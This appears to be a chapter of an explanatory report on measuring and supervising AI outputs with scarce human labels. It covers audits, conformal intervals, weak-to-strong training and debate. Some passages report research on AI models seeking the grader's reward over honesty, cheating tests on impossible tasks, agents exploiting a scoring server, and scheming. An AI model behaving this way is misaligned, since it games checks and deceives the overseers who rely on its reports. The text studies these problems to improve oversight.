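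Across four benchmarks, the correction reduced the average calibration error from 0.257 to 0.186. When the reward model chose the best of 16 solutions, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%, compared with 54.3% for a majority vote. Leaving out either stage lowered accuracy by less than a point, about as much as results varied between training runs. The evidence that the correction improves calibration is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps the model choose better solutions.

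### Labelling where the policy has gone

When people compare the policy's current answers, the reward model trained on those new comparisons can interpolate where it previously had to extrapolate. In the first example, a doctor could compare A = (1, 2) with the 800-word C = (0, 8). A minus C is (1, −6), so if the doctor prefers A, the training step lowers the weight on length by six times as much as it raises the weight on the guideline.

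Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If a developer trains a new reward model in each of k rounds, and the policy moves d/k in each, the gold score is

k × (d/k)[α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the gain from relabelling, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. This gain cannot grow indefinitely. Relabelling leaves α unchanged, so in this model it does not reduce ordinary noise in the proxy.

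In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of relabelling on a small policy, with a gold model providing the labels in place of people. In each round they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model and optimised the policy again. Over-optimisation decreased, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones. Restarting from the original policy each round was also safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, because continued policies often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

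When labels are still available, uncertainty can be a reason to check an answer instead of avoiding it. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds the uncertainty to the predicted reward while a simulated robot arm is learning. The program tries movements that look both promising and uncertain, then requests comparisons of them. Once it has used up its budget of comparisons, it stops exploring this way and follows its learned policy. On average, it needed less experience than methods without this uncertainty bonus. A developer could similarly send answer B to a doctor while doctors have time, and penalise it only when they don't.

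### Learning to please the grader

Even with an accurate grader, a policy might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, instead of learning to do the task well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a reward-seeking policy behaves identically to one that learned to do the task well, so no number of correctly graded cases can distinguish them.

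The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

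The experiment used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The researchers used 14 coding tests to check whether the documents had simply made the late version more responsive to anyone's preferences. The tests involved conflicting preferences about style, such as which quotation marks to use. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Its behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader. The trend varied in strength between tests and was observed in a single training run.

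A second model, gpt-oss-120b, showed a similar effect after other researchers trained it to cheat on tests. The average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Fresh labels may not remove this tendency. They correct the reward where the grader was wrong, but a policy that predicts the new grader's verdicts will also score well. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may only update the model's predictions of what the grader rewards in the situations the training covers, so the model could still behave differently where it predicts no grading.

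## Correcting imputed scores with a random audit

A developer who only needs an average score can correct an AI judge's errors without knowing what causes them. The judge scores every output, people check a random sample, and the sample shows how far the judge's average is from the average people would have given.

### Adding the average correction

Let f be the judge's verdict on an output, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let Y be the verdict of a person who checks it. With N outputs and a random audit of n of them, the estimate of the true pass rate is

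(average of f over all N outputs) + (average of Y − f over the n audited outputs).

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance as

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N.

The second term accounts for the N outputs being a sample of what the model might write. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 medical answers. Doctors audit 400 and find that it wrongly passed 10% of them and wrongly failed 2%. The correction Y − f is −1 for the wrongly passed answers, +1 for the wrongly failed ones and 0 for the rest. It averages −0.08, so the corrected pass rate is 72%. Its variance is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136, which makes the margin

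1.96 × √(0.1136/400 + 0.16/10,000) = 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points. The doctors' verdicts alone would have a margin of 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28/400), or 4.4 points. Without the judge, the doctors would have to check about 670 answers to get the margin down to 3.4, so the judge saves them about 270 checks.

The number of labels saved varies a lot in practice. Angelopoulos and colleagues counted how many labels a researcher needs to establish a finding with and without a model's predictions. With predictions, detecting deforestation in the Amazon took 21 labels instead of 35, showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 instead of 449, and a question about health insurance took 5,569 instead of 6,653. In every application, treating the predictions as the truth gave an interval that did not contain the right answer.

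The formula requires a judge that was not trained on the audited cases. A reward model trained on the same 400 answers may reproduce their audited verdicts almost perfectly, so the measured correction would be close to zero even though its errors on the other 9,600 remained. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) deals with this by training several models, each on part of the verified cases, and measuring each model's errors on the rest.

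### When a poor judge adds nothing

The developer can give the judge a weight λ:

λ × (average of f over all outputs) + (average of Y − λf over the audited outputs).

With λ = 0 this is the audit alone, and with λ = 1 it is the plain correction. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. When N is much larger than n, the variance is smallest at

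λ = Cov(Y, f) / Var(f),

which is the regression slope from the ore problem. The remaining variance is (1 − ρ²) times that of the audit alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the doctors'. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves a quarter of the checks, and a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%.

The table gives 95% margins, in percentage points, for an audit of 400 answers when the true pass rate is 72%.

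| Judge | Plain correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| The judge in the example | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Passes every answer | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Passes 80% of answers at random | 5.9 | 4.4 |

If the judge scores at random, the plain correction gives a worse estimate than ignoring the judge, because the judge's noise enters the estimate. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) estimates the best weight for the judge's scores from the data, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. A small audit gives only an imprecise estimate of this weight, which can reduce the gain.

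*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) tested a weak judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, on two sets of human-rated chatbot answers. With about 10% of the answers audited, adding the judge's scores had the same effect as having 2% more human labels on one set and 40% fewer on the other. The 95% intervals still contained the true average in 95.0% and 94.6% of trials, so they remained reliable even where the judge's scores made the estimate less precise.

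### A guarantee from the draw

This guarantee needs no assumption that similar outputs get similar verdicts. The doctors' verdicts on all 10,000 answers are fixed numbers, most of them unknown, and chance enters only through the choice of the 400. Every answer has the same 4% chance of selection. If dᵢ is the correction for answer i, the expected average correction in the audit is

(1/400) × Σ 0.04dᵢ = (1/10,000) × Σ dᵢ,

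which is the average correction for the whole pool. The judge's errors can all concern one disease, or come from a policy that has learned to exploit the judge, and the equation still holds.

Survey researchers used this formula, under the name "difference estimator", long before anyone applied it to AI. Statisticians call the approach design-based inference, and it is why Wadoux and colleagues wanted to test forest maps at randomly chosen places. Kriging, by contrast, is model-based, so its reported variance is only as accurate as the assumed variogram.

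Kriging relies on assumptions, but it gives an estimate and an error for each place, while the audit gives them only for the average. About 1,000 of the judge's 8,000 passes are wrong, and the doctors have found roughly 40 of them. The same audit results could come from errors spread evenly over all subjects or from a judge that passes every answer about a few rare diseases. A patient with one of those diseases therefore can't use the 72% average to judge how reliable the answers about it are.

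The audit can miss rare dangerous answers. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, 400 random checks will find none of them 67% of the time. The audit also can't correct mistakes that the doctors share.

### Checking the easy or the suspicious cases

Verified cases are often not a random sample. Doctors may have checked the answers that were quick to read or that someone had complained about. Geostatisticians call this preferential sampling, meaning that the choice of where to measure depends on the quantity being measured. *MCEM and SAEM Algorithms for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling* (2021) gives the example of pollution monitors, which people tend to put near sources of pollution.

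Peter Diggle and colleagues proposed a model of the problem in 2010. The density of monitors is proportional to exp(βS), where S is the pollution at a place and β is how strongly the choice of places depends on pollution. If S has a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², the average pollution at the monitors is about m + βσ². With β = 1.5 and a variance of 1, that average is 1.5 standard deviations too high, and installing more monitors by the same rule doesn't reduce the error. *Exact Bayesian Inference for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling* (2022) cites this work for the warning that ignoring the dependence can bias the results. The exponential formula is only an analogy for how doctors choose answers to check, but the bias arises in the same way.

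Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 answers look suspicious, and the judge wrongly passed 600 of those. Among the 8,000 routine answers, it wrongly passed 400 and wrongly failed 200. The error totals are the same as before, and the true pass rate is still 72%. The table shows the expected result of three ways of using 400 checks.

| Audited answers | Average correction | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|
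| 400 routine | −2.5 points | 77.5% |
| 200 suspicious and 200 routine, counted equally | −16.3 points | 63.8% |
| 200 suspicious and 200 routine, weighted | −8 points | 72% |

The weighted version divides each correction by the answer's probability of selection, π:

(average of f over all outputs) + (1/N) × Σ (Y − f)/π,

where the sum runs over the audited answers. A suspicious answer had a 10% chance of selection, so its correction counts for 10 answers. A routine one had a 2.5% chance and counts for 40.

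The developer has to know these probabilities, which is easy if a random number generator selects the answers and someone keeps the record. If doctors choose answers by intuition, nobody knows the probabilities. Geostatisticians who inherit a network of monitors similarly have to model how people chose the sites. Weighting can't correct for an audit that gave some answers no chance of selection, as in the first row of the table. The suspicious answers are then outside the verified region, so any estimate for them is extrapolation.

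### Which outputs to audit

Checking suspicious answers more often can reduce the margin, but only slightly in this example. The weighted audit above has a margin of about 3.3 points, almost the same as a simple random audit. The best split makes the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its corrections. Here that means checking about 120 suspicious answers and 280 routine ones, which gives a margin of about 3.1 points.

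Another option is to use the judge's verdicts only to split the answers into groups for sampling. The doctors check 320 of the 8,000 passed answers and 80 of the 2,000 failed ones, and find that 87.5% and 10% of those checked, respectively, are right. Weighting these rates by the size of each group gives 0.8 × 87.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 72%. The margin is 3.2 points, the same as for the correction with the best weight. Both methods use the same information from the judge, so combining them does not reduce the margin further.

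The same overlap appears in real data. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, replayed audits on people's preferences between chatbot replies and on the answers of 19 question-answering systems, using human labels for a quarter of each pool. They sorted outputs into ten bins by the judge's score, sampled each bin in proportion to its size and averaged the human verdicts. On the preference data, sampling without the bins gave a squared error 7% to 62% higher. With the bins, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human labels, reduced the error by only 1.00% to 5.27% across both kinds of data.

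Assigning more labels where the judge was unsure was riskier. Across the 19 systems, its effect on squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain about its highest-scoring bin, so the rule cut that bin's labels from 25 to five, but people had found 23% of the answers in it unsupported by their cited evidence.

Liu and colleagues also tried using early labels to decide how to allocate later ones. Early verdicts then affect how many labels a bin receives, and therefore how much those verdicts count in the final average, which can bias the estimate. For one such rule, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 75% to 91% of trials, depending on the system. A milder version lowered the error for 17 of the 19 systems relative to an allocation based on scores alone, but its intervals still contained the true value only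 88% to 94% of the time.

More accurate estimates for each system don't guarantee a better choice among them. Allocating labels by the judge's confidence improved the estimates for 13 of the 19 systems, but it picked the best system in only 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score bins and averaging the human verdicts. That seems right for most developers, since it doesn't require fitting a model and its intervals are simple to calculate.

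### Reusing an old audit

Developers test new models all the time, and auditing each one is expensive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a correction that can sometimes reuse old labels:

true accuracy = (judge's pass rate − b) / (a − b),

where a is the share of right answers that the judge passes and b is the share of wrong ones. For the study's example judge, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, it turns the reported 60% back into (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 50%.

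The formula works for a new set of answers even if the share of right answers changes, as long as a and b stay the same, but the average correction can then be wrong. Suppose 75% of the answers in the old audit were right. At that accuracy this judge's errors cancel, so the average correction is zero and the estimate for the new model stays at 60%, ten points too high.

In tests on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies, the study corrected GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts using human labels for 10% of the comparisons. For each of six models, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and none of the seven judges would have improved on using the same human labels alone. With this correction formula, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be correct at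 least 85% of the time to be worth using, even in the most favourable case. Claude Opus 4.6 came close, and GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

The error rates may also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's lead in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
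|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | – |
| Judge, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate audit of each model, with tuned weights | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its pass rates for right and wrong answers differed by only 9 points, compared with 38 for Qwen. Assuming equal error rates for the two models made the comparison far worse than leaving the scores uncorrected. Separate audits identified the better model, although their interval missed the true lead. Two of the other three intervals from separate audits, which used a second judge or twice as many labels, also missed it. All four intervals drew on the same set of questions, so one unlucky sample could explain the misses. A developer comparing two models should still audit both.

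### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no available doctor can say which diagnosis is right, but a cardiologist can rule out heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a model's accuracy from such answers. For a question with K options, each in a different specialist's field, a program picks one specialist at random and asks whether their option is correct. A "yes" is an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out one option.

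A right answer from the model never matches an option that a specialist has correctly ruled out. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the program chose the specialist at random. If q is the share of the model's answers that avoid the ruled-out option, then 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), and the accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and q = 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. A rejection carries less information than a full verdict, so matching the precision of n full verdicts takes n × [1 + (K − 2)/A] rejections, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. In this example, replacing 400 full verdicts takes about 1,540 rejections.

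On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-5-nano was 92.7% accurate according to the full answer key. Yin and colleagues estimated its accuracy as 92.7% from 300 rejections (standard error 2.7 points) and 92.9% from 300 ordinary labels (standard error 1.5 points). Combining the ordinary labels with 900 rejections gave 91.9% and reduced the standard error to 1.1 points. The method did much worse on a small set of financial reports with 16 possible industries, where the standard error from rejections alone was 16.5 points. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise language models into teams, and the resulting teams beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

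Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from known answers instead of collecting them from specialists, so the results leave out human mistakes, which the formula multiplies by K − 1. The formula also requires the specialist to be chosen at random. A real hospital would send the case to the specialist whose field looked most relevant, which is preferential sampling again, but of experts instead of cases. That specialist would tend to rule out the same tempting option that the model had chosen. If a wrong answer matched the ruled-out option 60% of the time instead of a third, a model with 70% accuracy would have q = 0.82, and the formula would give an accuracy of 46%.

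### An interval for a single output

Conformal prediction uses an audit to put an interval around each score. Suppose the judge marks answers out of 100 and doctors mark a random 400 of them. The developer ranks the 400 absolute differences between the judge's and doctors' marks and takes the 361st smallest. If that difference is 18 points, an unchecked answer that the judge marked 70 gets an interval from 52 to 88.

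At least 90% of such intervals will contain the doctor's mark, assuming only that the 401 answers are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new answer's gap is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 401, so the chance that it is among the 361 smallest is at least 361/401, or just over 90%. Drawing the audit at random from the same pool makes the answers exchangeable however bad the judge is, though a bad judge produces wide intervals.

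Each answer gets its own interval, but the 90% is an average over answers. If the intervals are right for 95% of routine answers and 45% of answers about rare diseases, and one answer in ten concerns a rare disease, they are right 90% of the time overall. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the method gives a set of possible verdicts instead of an interval. The judge in the first example is wrong on 12% of answers, so at 90% confidence every set has to contain both "right" and "wrong", which gives a patient no information.

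Further training of the policy breaks exchangeability, because the new answers come from a different distribution. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published a weighted version for this case in 2019. It weights each audited answer by its kind's share of the new answers divided by that kind's share of the old pool. If answers about rare diseases rise from 5% to 30%, each one in the audit gets a weight of 6 and the rest get 0.74. The developer then finds the gap that covers 90% of the total weight, treating the new answer's own gap as infinitely large. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same kind of weights to correct an average after such a shift.

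The weighted version requires the judge to be as accurate on each kind of answer as it was before. If the developer sorts answers only by disease, a policy that has learned to exploit the judge violates this requirement. Weighting also makes the audit less informative. By a standard approximation, the 400 weighted answers are about as informative as 170 equally weighted ones. For a language model, the developer can calculate the weights exactly from the ratio of the probabilities that the old and new policies assign to each answer. With long answers, these ratios vary so much that a few audited cases can account for nearly all the total weight.

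If only one of 400 audited answers concerned a rare disease, and such answers now make up 30% of the total, that audited answer gets a weight of 120. A new answer about a rare disease gets the same weight, which is 23% of the total weight. This leaves 77% for the audited gaps, less than the 90% required, so the interval runs from 0 to 100 until doctors check more answers about rare diseases.

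## Extending supervision from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

A random audit works only if someone can check any case it selects, and for some tasks nobody can. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned with one such task, judging whether a body of research shows that a new AI model is safe. Any verdict on that has to be extrapolated from easier tasks.

### Fitting a trend to the easy cases

Simple kriging pulls its estimates back to the mean as the distance from the data grows. If values rise or fall steadily across a region, geostatisticians add a trend to the model:

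Z(x) = β₀ + β₁x + e(x).

The straight line is the trend, and e(x) is a residual with the usual kind of covariance. Kriging with a trend again minimises the expected squared error, but its weights must reproduce any straight line exactly, which they do if Σ λᵢ = 1 and Σ λᵢxᵢ = x₀.

For the two verified points at 0 and 1, these conditions fix the weights at 1 − x₀ and x₀. Midway between the points, both weights are 0.5 and the variance is 0.47, as in ordinary kriging. At position 3, the weights are −2 and 3. If the measured values are 2 and 1, the estimate there is −1, which lies on the straight line through the two points. The variance is 8.97, compared with 1.49 for ordinary kriging.

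With more points, the residuals improve estimates close to the data, but their influence fades with distance. Far beyond the data, the estimate is the trend alone. The reported variance is then the sill plus a term for uncertainty in β₀ and β₁, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the trend isn't a straight line.

Suppose doctors can grade medical answers at difficulty levels 1 to 5, and an AI judge agrees with them less often as the level rises. A developer wants to know how accurate the judge is at level 10, where no doctor can grade. The table shows two trends fitted by least squares to the judge's accuracy, in percent.

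| Level | Measured | 99.6 − 3x | 96.0 − 0.492x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| 2 | 94 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| 3 | 91 | 90.6 | 91.6 |
| 4 | 88 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| 5 | 84 | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| 8 | – | 75.6 | 64.5 |
| 10 | – | 69.6 | 46.8 |

Both trends come within 0.6 points of every measurement. At level 10, the straight line gives a 95% interval of 65% to 75% and the curve gives one of 40% to 54%, if the deviations from each trend are independent. The intervals don't overlap because each is calculated as if its trend had the right form. More grades at levels 1 to 5 would eventually show which of the two fits better, but they could never rule out a trend that follows one of them up to level 5 and then drops.

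A neural network also extrapolates in some particular way, which depends on its architecture and training. The comparison with kriging is only an analogy, since nobody can write down the network's trend. *notes on learning the prior*, an explanatory essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a worry of this kind that Paul Christiano raised. A policy that gives whatever answer would look best to its overseers may be easier to learn than an accurate one. Like a reward-seeking policy, it can look just as good as the accurate policy on every question the overseers can check.

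### Training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones

Some researchers expect that reinforcement learning on an ever broader range of mostly checkable tasks will also make models better at tasks that nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for this suggestion. The breadth of training makes the argument plausible, because an uncheckable task may have enough in common with some of the checkable ones to bring the problem closer to interpolation. One possible example is writing, which models already do well although no program can verify good prose. Bowkis and colleagues don't accept this example, because people can judge prose fairly reliably and models learn from those judgments.

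Researchers can test easy-to-hard transfer by training a model only on easy questions and scoring it on hard ones whose answers they have withheld. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes two encouraging results from 2024. Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found that policies trained on easy data didn't necessarily transfer to harder data, but that reward models could. The second result matters more for imputed judgments, because it suggests that a scorer can sometimes judge answers to harder questions than any it learned from.

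Kordi and colleagues then ran a more detailed test and got worse results. They estimated each question's difficulty from the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models, using the Rasch model from educational testing. The Rasch model is the Bradley–Terry formula with a language model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of two answers' scores. They divided each of six datasets into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest, trained a model on each group alone and tested it on the other nine. They did this with seven Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

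Training on one group mostly helped with groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difficulty gap grew, and at large gaps the trained model sometimes did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighbouring groups, but its performance fell quickly on the harder half. Transfer was close to zero on school science questions, and moderate on school arithmetic for the Qwen models but not for Llama. Because transfer varied this much between datasets, a developer could not have predicted it on one subject from measurements on another.

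These results may make transfer look worse than it would be in practice, because each group contained only about 76 to 1,200 questions and the models learned by copying correct answers, without reinforcement learning. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several training methods on planning problems that can be drawn as graphs. Training on small graphs improved results on larger ones with every method except plain copying, and GRPO did best. But when the test presented the same procedure in a different form, training had almost no benefit or made results worse. Models may therefore transfer more easily to a harder version of a familiar task than to an unfamiliar task of the same difficulty. Judging a safety case differs from the checkable tasks in both difficulty and form.

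Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are often not hard for models. The strongest correlation between a human measure and model difficulty was 0.56, for answer length in one mathematics dataset, and most were close to zero. They conclude that the earlier studies, which relied partly or wholly on human ratings, may have overestimated transfer. But supervision has to extend from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, so human difficulty may be the more relevant measure for it. If so, the low correlation is mildly good news, because the tasks that people find easy already include some that are hard for models.

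### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Weak-to-strong experiments put a weak AI model in the place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels the examples, a stronger model learns from those labels, and the researchers measure how much of the gap between the two the student closes:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

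Collin Burns and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), they found that a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap when its only supervisor was a GPT-2-level model. This is surprising because training rewards the student for matching the weak labels, including the mistakes. Theorists have offered several explanations, including that training stops before the student learns all of its teacher's errors.

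*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a student can surpass its supervisor if pre-training has already brought it close enough to a good solution. The student improves at first, then levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's bias. Because the weak labels share that bias, adding more of them would not remove it. On the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, human judgment is systematically flawed by definition, so the student may level off early.

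In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000, recovered 0.97.

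One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.75, is close to the nearest-neighbour methods described earlier. It favours training examples whose weak label matches the labels of their neighbours in the strong model's embedding, and discards half of the data. A label that differs from its neighbours' is more likely to be a mistake, so the method uses smoothness to test the supervisor. This test would not catch a mistake the supervisor makes throughout a neighbourhood.

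The best method also worked on mathematics and code. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the larger model's preferences badly, and they tried only one simple way of doing so.

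The researchers hope that a general solution would let developers extend supervision to problems whose results nobody can grade. But their agents could submit predictions without limit to a server that held the true labels and returned the share of the gap recovered. The agents also exploited patterns unrelated to supervision, such as the fact that the most common answer to a mathematics problem is often correct. The researchers could recognise these tricks and use the true labels to measure how well a method worked, but no such server exists for an uncheckable task.

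The other experiments also depended on hidden answers. The most recent, *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), trains models on 50,000 tasks built from 18 functions, then tests them on six unseen functions and on four kinds of harder task. This design separates unfamiliar problems from harder ones, but it works only because every task's solutions can be checked. In a related study, Anthropic had agents develop training methods against ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best method still helped in a separate audit of the model's behaviour and on a model 4.5 times larger. That is good evidence of transfer from one measurement to another, but an experiment with measurable outcomes cannot show transfer to outcomes that can't be measured.

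### When nobody can score the real task

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish a true task from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to supervise. Their example of a true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The proxy might be predicting the results of existing honesty tests. A model could learn a lot about what makes other models behave honestly by practising on the proxy. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Nobody can measure how well the skill transfers to the true task without a way to score that task.

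Science usually recovers from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light, and gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety can't rely on this process, because the experiment that exposes an over-optimistic assessment may be the release of a dangerous model. They point out that bad behaviour seems to increase with difficulty. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. A trend fitted to tasks the model could do honestly might have missed this.

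Combining evidence is a separate problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose the reader starts at 50%, and each result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave. The reader still thinks there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers carry no information. The probability of scheming is then

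0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

which is about fifty times higher. A hundred more papers that rely on the same theory would not bring it below 5%. Every one of the papers could be sound on its own terms, so reviewing them one by one would not reveal the problem. AI researchers could make it worse, because copies of one model share their training and probably many of their mistakes.

Another approach is to break the hard judgment into parts that people can check. This works only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, which Bowkis and colleagues consider an open question. Someone also has to put the parts back together. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which one AI divides a claim into subclaims and a second, the estimator, gives each a probability. The first AI then picks a probability it considers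 too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The paper proves that an honest estimator can, on average, beat a dishonest opponent without much more computation than the opponent uses.

The result is purely theoretical, and it guarantees that an honest debater can win only if their argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. The procedure rejects other arguments even if they are correct. Erring in this direction is sensible in a safety assessment, but it may leave important true claims unproved.

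### Putting the assumptions into words

A developer who has to extrapolate could at least let people decide how. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) argued that a neural network's way of extrapolating comes from details of its training and may be nothing like what a sensible person would conclude from the same data. Christiano therefore proposed replacing it with a written text, Z, containing a few pages of assumptions, models and estimates.

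1. People judge how plausible Z is before they look at the data. This gives Prior(Z).
2. People take Z as true and predict the verdict y on single cases x. A network f learns to imitate their predictions.
3. A program searches for the text that maximises log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), where the sum runs over the verified cases.
4. People use the winning text to judge a random sample of the new cases, and the network learns to imitate them on the rest.

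The network only has to interpolate, because its human examples now come from the new cases. The extrapolation takes place in Z, where people can read it. In the example of the AI judge, one text might state that accuracy falls by three points per level and another that it falls faster with each level. If the two fit the verified cases equally well, the sum in step 3 is the same for both, and the choice depends on Prior(Z). If people consider the second text three times as plausible, it scores higher by log 3. The method makes someone defend the choice of trend, though it adds no evidence about level 10.

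Christiano named two main difficulties. Searching for a good text, Z, may be much harder than training a network on the data. And a few pages of notes cannot contain everything a network learns from billions of examples, so judgments based on them might be worse than the network's own. To compete, Z might have to be as large as a library, and people would then need AI help to consult it, through a debate or a similar procedure. In later comments on the post, Christiano was less optimistic about this and thought Z might have to look much like the weights of a neural network.

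Step 4 also controls only average quality. Like a random audit, it can miss a disastrous answer that the network rarely gives, as Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment. Christiano agreed and regarded this as a separate problem.

Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger addressed the problem of a very large Z in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), which *notes on learning the prior* explains in detail. Suppose Z consists of 1,000 statements, each 99% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. If they are all rewordings of one statement, the chance is 99%. Prior(Z) therefore depends almost entirely on how the statements are related, but a person can consider only a few of them at a time.

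Sorting the statements into independent groups may not work either. Irving's example starts with a sentence about huskies resembling wolves and changes it a little at a time until it becomes a sentence about ripe tomatoes being red. Each sentence is closely related to the next, so there is no natural place to divide them into groups, even though the first and last are unrelated.

Checking the statements in pairs isn't enough, as a variation on an example from the *notes* shows. Suppose a four-sided die is rolled, A is the statement "1 or 2", and B is "1 or 3". If C is "1 or 4", a roll of 1 makes all three statements true. If C is "2 or 3", no roll does. In both versions, each statement has a probability of 1/2 and each pair has a probability of 1/4. A reviewer who examined every pair would miss the difference between a background text that might be true and one that can't be. Similarly, Bowkis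 and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated.

Irving and Shah hoped that researchers could identify the kinds of dependence that make small-scale checks fail. Commenting on the *notes*, Irving said the approach might still be safe if the error from checking a few statements at a time is smaller than the available safety margin, or if developers find a way to restrict a model to acting on knowledge that people can understand.

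### Modelling what the evaluator believes

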